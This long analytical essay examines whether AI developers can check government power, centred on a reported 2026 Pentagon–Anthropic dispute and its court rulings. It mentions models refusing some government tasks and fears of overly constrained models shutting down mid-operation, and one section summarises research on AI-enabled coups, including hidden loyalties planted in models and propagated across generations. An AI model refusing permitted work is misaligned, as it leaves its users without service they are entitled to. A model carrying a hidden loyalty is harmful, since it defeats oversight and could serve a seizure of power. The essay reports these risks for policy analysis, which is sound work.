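Like the merchants, developers deal repeatedly with a government that can single out any one of them, the danger the guild existed to counter. Because there are so few developers, they are in a better position than most merchants were. Greif noted that the large Italian cities did not need a league like the Hansa, because each was important enough that the ports where it traded would suffer if it left. A developer with a clear lead may not need one either.

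Frontier AI developers have no way to punish a member of their group who breaks ranks. The Pentagon was finalising an agreement with OpenAI as it moved to designate Anthropic, according to the University of Oxford, and no industry body could have penalised OpenAI for signing. The Frontier Model Forum has no monopoly privileges to withdraw, and a body that punished a member for selling to the government would run into antitrust law. If Harbord and von der Fehr are right, this matters less, since the cost of training a frontier model already keeps the group small. But if barriers to entry protect the group from the state, they may also protect it from competition.

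The guild was also beyond the ruler's reach. Its officers sat in Genoa or in the German towns, where a foreign ruler could not arrest them, cancel their charter or threaten the guild's trade. This was true of the ruler of Tabriz, a Persian city that Genoa embargoed in the 1340s after he confiscated its merchants' goods. American developers, by contrast, have their offices, staff and most of their customers under the government they would be resisting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that when Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, he declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic.

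Medieval rulers often welcomed guilds because guilds made rulers' promises believable to merchants, which brought more trade. A modern government could benefit in the same way, since suppliers that do not fear being blacklisted have less reason to avoid working with it, though officials who expect to get their way by threats will not see this as a benefit.

### Surveillance intermediaries

Technology companies have sometimes resisted the American government without forming anything like a guild. Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) uses its title for companies such as Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which stand between the government and people's data. Rozenshtein argues that these companies have the means to constrain surveillance as well as help it, and that both conviction and money motivate them to constrain it. Earlier scholars had expected a few large companies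 to make surveillance easier, because officials can control them more readily than millions of users.

He identified three ways a company can resist government surveillance. The first is litigation, in which the company stops cooperating voluntarily, insists on correct procedure for every request and challenges doubtful ones in court. The second is technical design, in which it builds products that make surveillance harder, for instance with encryption that the company itself cannot undo. The third is political mobilisation, in which it rallies legislators and the public against a surveillance practice.

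Much of the effect is indirect. According to the abstract of *Surveillance Intermediaries*, companies expose surveillance agencies to more control by Congress, the courts and other parts of the executive branch. Of the three means, Rozenshtein judged that taking a dispute to the public or to another branch of government strengthens democratic supervision, while designing products that prevent the government from using its lawful powers undermines it.

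Microsoft's dispute over emails stored in Ireland shows how a company can be overruled. Microsoft refused a federal warrant for the emails in 2013, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court. In March 2018, before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which required American providers to hand over data wherever they keep it. Microsoft's refusal had forced the government to obtain a clear law, which Microsoft then had to follow.

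Companies have been far less consistent than this case suggests. A chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), describes how Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables during the Second World War and for thirty years afterwards, although the arrangement had no legal basis once the war ended. It stopped after a Senate committee exposed it, but the company began cooperating informally again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From October 2001, AT&T gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to enormous amounts of internet traffic, years before Congress authorised the programme. In 2006 Google fought a subpoena for its users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Google was launching a censored search engine in China that same month, and many commentators suspected that it fought the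 subpoena to improve its reputation for privacy.

AI developers can use all three means, but their customers differ from Apple's. When Apple protects a phone, it pleases the person who bought it. When a developer sells a model to an intelligence agency, the customer is the government, and the people it may watch are not party to the sale. Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration agencies, is in this position. In March 2026, protesters at its new headquarters in Florida accused it of enabling surveillance and deportations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*. Such a company may still refuse some work, but doing so will not please its customer.

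### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In December 2015 two attackers killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. A federal judge ordered Apple to disable some of the phone's security features. Apple refused, arguing that the government lacked the legal authority and that complying would harm its users' security, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, criticised the demand in an open letter. Almost half of Americans took Apple's side, according to Rozenshtein, who called the outcome a surprise victory.

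Apple's victory was narrow. In March 2016 the Justice Department dropped the case because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether the government could have compelled Apple, and the FBI got the data it wanted.

Apple was independent, and it had enough power to delay the FBI and make the dispute national. It is less clear whether the government was overreaching, since a judge had approved the order, though under a general statute from 1789 that does not mention phones. Apple was answerable for its refusal because it made its case in court and before Congress. It was much less answerable for its earlier decision to strengthen the iPhone's software so that Apple itself could no longer get in. No court or legislature reviewed that decision, and it was the reason the FBI needed a special order.

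Google, Microsoft and Facebook were among the companies that filed briefs supporting Apple. They risked little, since the government had demanded nothing of them in this case and they had no sale to give up.

### The coalition of 2013

Reform Government Surveillance was a more lasting effort. In December 2013, six months after Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA surveillance, AOL, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo published joint principles for changing the law. They asked governments to stop collecting data in bulk, to submit to independent courts and to let companies publish how many demands they receive.

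For once, all the members' commercial interests were aligned. *Cooperation or Resistance?* explains that the leaks had cost American technology companies money, especially through lost foreign customers. No member could gain by staying loyal to the NSA, so the coalition never faced a prisoner's dilemma.

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The coalition had campaigned for the act, but it is hard to say how much the campaign mattered. Civil liberties groups had pressed for the same change, a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful a month earlier, and the provision behind it had just expired. The records also came from telephone companies, which were not members of the coalition.

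The coalition was independent of the agencies it criticised, complained about overreach, and left the decision to Congress. But it could only persuade, so by the four conditions it was a lobby that helped other institutions act as checks. Its members mostly acted separately when they took on the more burdensome resistance of lawsuits and encryption. They also did not always favour privacy. In 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter supported a successful campaign by internet providers to end the providers' privacy obligations to customers.

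### Developers in a seizure of power

Answerability matters more as the companies' products become more powerful. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize control of a state with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The study warns that leaders could replace them with AI systems trained to obey one person, that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and that a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

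In the study, developers are a barrier to all this. They can train models to refuse to help break the law, and can write limits into their contracts that a government cannot change on its own. Davidson and colleagues want contracts to give both sides a veto over particularly dangerous projects. They also want armies to buy from several independent developers, so that one company's systems could not control the whole force if they had a hidden loyalty.

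But they list the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt a coup. They think an executive at a leading developer is the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until an army bought a system that had it. Outsiders might not notice the loyalty. In one experiment the study cites, researchers who could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

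The study's scenarios involve systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when it appeared, but its advice about auditors applies even if no executive would attempt what they describe. A company that can stop a government from misusing a military system must have some control over that system, and without outside inspection nobody else can tell whether it uses that control for anything else. Joint action could make this worse, because developers that rely on one another's models or agree to keep one another's secrets are less able to catch a rival's misconduct.

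### Three hypothetical cases

In a hypothetical case, a security agency orders five developers to search their users' private conversations for critics of the government, without a warrant or any statute that allows it. All five refuse, publish the order and sue jointly, but say they will comply if the highest court rules against them. Each earns at most a small part of its revenue from the state, and the agency cannot search the conversations without them. Their response is a check on government, and the joint lawsuit makes it collective.

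In another country, the legislature passes a law that gives developers 72 hours to report serious accidents. The developers announce that hospitals and tax offices will lose access to their models until the legislature repeals the law. They are independent, and they have more power than the companies in the first case. But they are using that power against ordinary regulation, and they refuse to accept the decision of the body entitled to overrule them. This is a private veto, and would be even if the law were badly written.

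A single developer supplies an army's planning software and earns a third of its revenue from the contract. During a disputed election, a general asks it to remove a block that stops the software from planning operations against the country's own citizens. The law forbids such operations. The developer refuses and informs the legislature's defence committee and an outside auditor. Its independence is doubtful, since losing the contract might ruin it, and it can only delay the general, since a competitor could replace the software in three months. It still meets the conditions, though barely, because it refused and three months may be long enough for the legislature or a court to stop the general.

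## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 as a test

Anthropic came under heavy government pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon, and its rivals had a few days to decide whether to support it or take its place. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her decision in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

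### From the contract to the deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

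The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From early December to early March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

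Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The first objection would lapse if models became reliable enough, and the second if Congress updated the law. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict the values its founders built the company on, and a new law would not resolve that objection. Whether Anthropic had the right to set these limits is a separate question from how the Pentagon responded to them.

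On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Michael could no longer give Anthropic an exception without departing from a published policy. The argument was also becoming public. Amodei's long January essay called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth on models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

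Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

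These two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the other that it is too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

### The sanctions

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

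Agencies began to comply that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

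Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. These are the company's own figures from a lawsuit, but they show that the pressure came mainly from the threat of losing every customer that sells to the military, which a supplier would find far harder to survive than losing the contract.

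The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252 and on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

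### What the rivals did

xAI accepted first. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an opinion article updated on 25 February, mentioned reports that xAI had signed an agreement that week letting the Pentagon use its model, Grok, in classified settings without restrictions. Until then Claude had been the only model integrated into the military's classified systems. So by the time Anthropic refused, the Pentagon already had another supplier under contract.

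OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines, and it argued against the designation. Hegseth had also threatened to turn to Google, whose staff later supported Anthropic in court.

OpenAI could share Anthropic's red lines and still sign because a company can oppose the two uses while giving up the right to refuse them. Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use provision, which removes that right, in every AI contract, so OpenAI's agreement must have contained it unless he made an exception. The table compares Anthropic's demands with what a supplier can keep under the provision.

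| Subject | Anthropic's demand | Under the lawful-use provision |
|---|---|---|
| General scope | Nearly all uses, after Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions | All lawful uses |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | A ban, even where the law allows it | A ban only where the law already has one |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A ban while models remain unreliable | A ban only where the law already has one |
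| Exceptions | The Pentagon asks Anthropic | The Pentagon needs no permission |
| Enforcement | By contract, with no view of how the Pentagon uses Claude | By technical safeguards, if the supplier may keep them |

OpenAI appears to have relied on a technical safeguard. In a memo to Anthropic staff on 27 February, which The Information published, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater" and that much of what they were telling the public was lies. His judgment should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer. A technical safeguard can stop a forbidden use as it happens, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. But a customer that has been promised all lawful uses has good grounds to demand that the supplier loosen any safeguard that blocks one.

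The dispute over exceptions was the Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander who had to call a supplier in the middle of an operation would reasonably see that requirement as a veto, even if the contract did not call it one.

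### Support from employees, trade groups and former officials

Employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic. They titled one of their open letters "We Will Not Be Divided" in response to the Pentagon's tactic of playing suppliers off against one another. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the sanctions would discourage professional debate among the people best placed to recognise catastrophic misuse of the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the appeals court in Washington, stressing that they were acting in their personal capacities.

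The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reproduces the appeals court's docket, lists no brief from a rival developer as a company up to the end of August. Four technology trade associations, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council, filed a joint brief.

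A trade association lets a company support a competitor without naming it to an important customer. The associations were also protecting their members. They told Lin that members were facing cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some would have to rebuild products they sell to the government because they had used Claude to make them. They feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

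Others who backed Anthropic in the appeals court included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Alan Rozenshtein also backed Anthropic, despite his criticism of how the two sides were making the rules. People who doubted Anthropic's right to draw the red lines could still object to the punishment. The docket lists only one brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

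### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under section 3252, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found mainly that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

For a retaliation claim, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If it shows all three, the government must show that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

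The government argued that it imposed the sanctions because of Anthropic's position on the contract. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the sanctions came only after he refused to remove the limits. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work. No one had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had risen. Trump and Hegseth both attacked the company's ideology when they announced the sanctions.

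Lin also relied on a government concession. In a filing that summer, the government said Anthropic might secretly alter its models to suit its moral views, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real worry, signing on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions.

Anthropic's final refusal and the public argument came in the same week, so the timing does little to show which one prompted the designation. Michael's memo listed both the contract terms and the press campaign as grounds, so the motives were probably mixed. Lin's conclusion depends partly on the rule that the government must prove it would have acted even without the press campaign.

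She found three further faults in the designation:

- Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed none.
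- An American company with a large federal business was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before the government branded it a security risk. The government had shown no emergency that would excuse it from giving them.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment for speaking, but it doesn't oblige the government to keep buying from it.

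### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI purchases while the United States was at war with Iran.

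On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the majority distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 without rejecting it, because section 4713 is broader. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

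Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should refer to hostile acts, as the words before it do. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes both phrases from Anthropic's later petition. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivering it, but as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

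Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because such a failure would harm the soldiers relying on the software whatever the manufacturer's intentions. The evidence that Claude Gov would behave this way was thin. The majority also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them. One incident that the government raised before Lin involved the ordinary commercial version, which had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

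The majority excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic prior notice as harmless error because Anthropic's eventual reply had not changed Hegseth's mind. It also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, attributing the designation to the failed contract talks. That goes further than calling the talks the main cause, and it is hard to reconcile with a memo that complained about the press.

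Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority's reasoning is weakest on this point, because every software company arranges, operates or controls its product while making it, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" excludes almost no one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

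| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Cause of the sanctions | Anthropic's public criticism | The failure of the contract talks |
| Lack of prior notice | A violation of due process | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation remains in force |

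The ruling also affects developers that signed the Pentagon's clause. According to the Mondaq summary, ordinary model training and safety guardrails can now count as manipulation if they risk denying the government something it needs. OpenAI's reported safety layer fits this description at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms, because it could stop the software from doing what an officer asked. A company that signed to avoid a designation may therefore still face one if its safeguards interfere with government use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly concluded that the government could now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

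### The state of the appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling conflicts with the California decision and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

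The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to defend when two federal courts have disagreed about why the same officials took the same action. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and courts grant few such petitions. No news of a decision had appeared by early December.

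The government also said it would appeal against Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Her injunction remained in force in the meantime. Anthropic was therefore excluded from Pentagon contracts under one law but protected from wider sanctions under another.

### The case for a collective refusal

Two days before the deadline, the Just Security article urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's demand, although it conceded that it might be too late for xAI. It gave three reasons why a rival that took Anthropic's place would regret it. The companies' safety promises would lose credibility if they gave in to the first powerful customer. A supplier could not verify that its technology was used only for "lawful purposes", because it cannot audit classified systems and officials can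 secretly reinterpret the law. And companies that help cause serious harm suffer for it for years, as Facebook did over ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

In the payoff game, this argument implies that the payoff from accepting alone is lower than it seems. If the rivals had believed it, their prisoner's dilemma would have become a stag hunt. The article also argued that the small number of frontier models gives suppliers leverage only if they act together.

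Several things kept the rivals from acting on this advice. xAI's agreement had already ruled out a complete refusal. Hegseth had announced that he had other vendors, which made the rivals think he was less likely to give way, and the Pentagon had committed to its clause in writing. As a result, probably no executive thought a joint refusal had the 57 percent chance of success it needed in the game.

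OpenAI also found a way to limit the damage to its reputation from accepting. It said it shared the red lines, and it opposed the designation, so it could present its agreement as a different way of protecting the same values. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a reputational penalty deters companies only if the public can tell acceptance from refusal. OpenAI's statements made that harder, and such support for a rival can make it easier to take the rival's business.

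Olson's distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods explains the rest of the pattern. OpenAI could argue against the designation and the trade associations could file briefs without giving up any sales, but any rival that refused would have lost the Pentagon's classified work. The employees, who had no sales to lose, went furthest.

The companies also faced practical obstacles. They had three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and the deadline, and their lawyers could not be sure that an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer would be legal.

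A partial refusal might still have worked. If OpenAI and Google had held out, the Pentagon would have had only Grok to replace Claude, which Hegseth had praised. He and Trump allowed six months for the transition, which suggests they knew Claude would be hard to remove. Anthropic made little use of this dependence, since Amodei had offered to help with the changeover. His offer made it easier to defend Anthropic against the charge of holding the military hostage, but it also gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise.

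### What restraint on the government resulted

Despite the dispute, the Pentagon got AI on its own terms. It kept its lawful-use clause and had at least two other suppliers. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented any act of mass surveillance or any use of autonomous weapons, or that officials were planning either. The Pentagon even used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

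The courts did more to restrain the sanctions. On 26 March, less than four weeks after the president's order, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors before they could do their full damage. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic in court, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Justice Department lawyers also told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The section 4713 order that survived applies only to work on Pentagon contracts.

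A future supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms can therefore expect to lose its military business, and perhaps its place in other companies' military contracts, but it has a fair chance of keeping its other business. That matters to a company like Anthropic. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, although the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars. A smaller supplier that depended on defence contractors might fail before the first hearing.

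Anthropic's strongest leverage came from a new product, Claude Mythos, which it offered to government agencies in April. Within weeks White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company, and press reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter that the whole government was handling. Officials who had called the company a threat wanted a capability they could not easily get elsewhere, so Anthropic benefited without any rival having to refuse anything.

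Of the four conditions for a check on government, Anthropic did well on independence and answerability. It survived the sanctions, took its case to court and offered to leave if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. It had little power over how the military uses AI, because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. The clearest overreach that anyone stopped was the punishment of Anthropic, which a judge stopped at the request of a single company.

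The dispute also did not bring the two sides closer. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits Lin found Anthropic had insisted on.

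## Whether companies should limit what the state may do

The two courts that heard Anthropic's case ruled on whether the government had punished the company lawfully. They did not settle whether a company ought to tell a state how it may use AI. Several writers who condemned the sanctions think a company should not.

*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) uses the term "reverse regulation" for private firms dictating the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology. Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines and thinks the designation was an abuse of power. He accepts that sellers often attach conditions to their products and that Anthropic had a legal right to do so. He objects that a company, rather than a legislature, drew these lines.

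### The case against private limits

Gantt argues that Anthropic's unelected leaders decided for almost 350 million Americans what the military may do with AI when they attached policy conditions to a defence contract, and that voters cannot remove them for it. He thinks this displaces democracy more completely than lobbying. An oil company that lobbies for fracking pursues its own interest and leaves the decision to Congress, whereas Anthropic claimed to be acting for everyone. The Pentagon's Emil Michael made a cruder version of the same complaint, quoted in Lawfare, when he refused to let one company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

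But a condition on a sale binds only a buyer who accepts it. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms and signed with OpenAI within hours, so Anthropic decided only what its own product would do. Michael's version has a further problem, because Congress had not passed the "all lawful uses" clause either. Hegseth imposed it by memo. Voters can at least punish a president for his defence secretary's memos, and they have no such power over Amodei. The argument that a buyer can refuse the terms also gets weaker as the number of other suppliers falls.

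Gantt's next premise is that private limits are fragile because a new chief executive or board could quietly rewrite them. His evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, which originally included a pledge to stop training new models if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic released a looser version on 24 February, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gantt expected a stock market listing, which has since happened, to make costly principles even harder to defend. Sylvain (2026), in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time*, drew the same lesson from two years at the Federal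 Trade Commission, where he watched companies change their positions when their financial incentives changed.

Outsiders could not easily have known what the limits were. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave, including that it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon, which were limited only by the contract.

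Government policy is also easy to change. OpenAI's agreement appears to rely on existing defence guidelines, and Alan Rozenshtein warned on the Lawfare podcast that the department can change them. Anthropic kept its two red lines, at a cost it later put in the billions, in the same week that it loosened its scaling policy. So private terms are probably no easier to change than a defence secretary's policy, but they are easier to change than a statute, which takes a vote of both houses to repeal.

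The premise that companies would struggle to enforce their limits has the most support. Gantt notes that Anthropic almost certainly cannot monitor some classified uses of Claude, and that federal judges would be very reluctant to stop a president from using AI in a military operation. Kat Duffy raises the same doubt about OpenAI's contract in the Council on Foreign Relations article. OpenAI said in a published Q&A that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, and that it didn't expect this to happen. Duffy calls this an "enforcement paradox", since OpenAI can enforce the contract only by walking away. Anthropic had also assumed that it was free to walk away, but it was designated a supply chain risk after offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

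Still, officials often keep to terms that outsiders cannot check, because their own lawyers read contracts and their own staff may report a breach. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two limits, which suggests it did not expect to ignore them without consequences, though it may have objected on principle. Secrecy weakens public law as well. Gantt treats the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 as a model of durable protection, but by his own account Congress had to amend it in 2008 after more domestic surveillance by the NSA came to light. But a statute can give judges and congressional committees the power to demand records, which a supplier does not have.

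Gantt's last premise is that private limits reduce the pressure to pass laws. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, no legislator would have held a hearing, and voters would not have learned how the administration wanted to use AI. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and public anger led to the 1978 act. Some defenders of the red lines say it is unrealistic to wait for a dysfunctional Congress. Gantt replies that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it.

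Events since February allow a partial test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills on military AI that senators had introduced by June. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The committee left out a provision in one of the earlier bills that let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. The draft is not a clear win for Anthropic's position. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.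 But versions of both red lines reached a major bill within four months of Anthropic's refusal.

This supports Gantt's claim more than it refutes it, because his claim concerns limits that a government accepts without fuss. Defence agencies had used Claude under Anthropic's limits since 2024, and Rozenshtein observed that, as late as February 2026, Congress had set no substantive rules on which military uses of AI were allowed. Legislators acted after the arrangement collapsed in public. That doesn't prove the collapse prompted them, since American forces were also using AI to choose targets in Iran that spring. Even so, Gantt's premise counts against red lines that a government accepts and in favour of those it loudly rejects, although his essay opposes drawing them.

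### The case for private limits

The simplest argument for private limits is that a seller may decline a sale. In the Pentagon dispute, Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another vendor, but neither can force the other to accept its terms. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) agrees and objects only to the Pentagon's threats.

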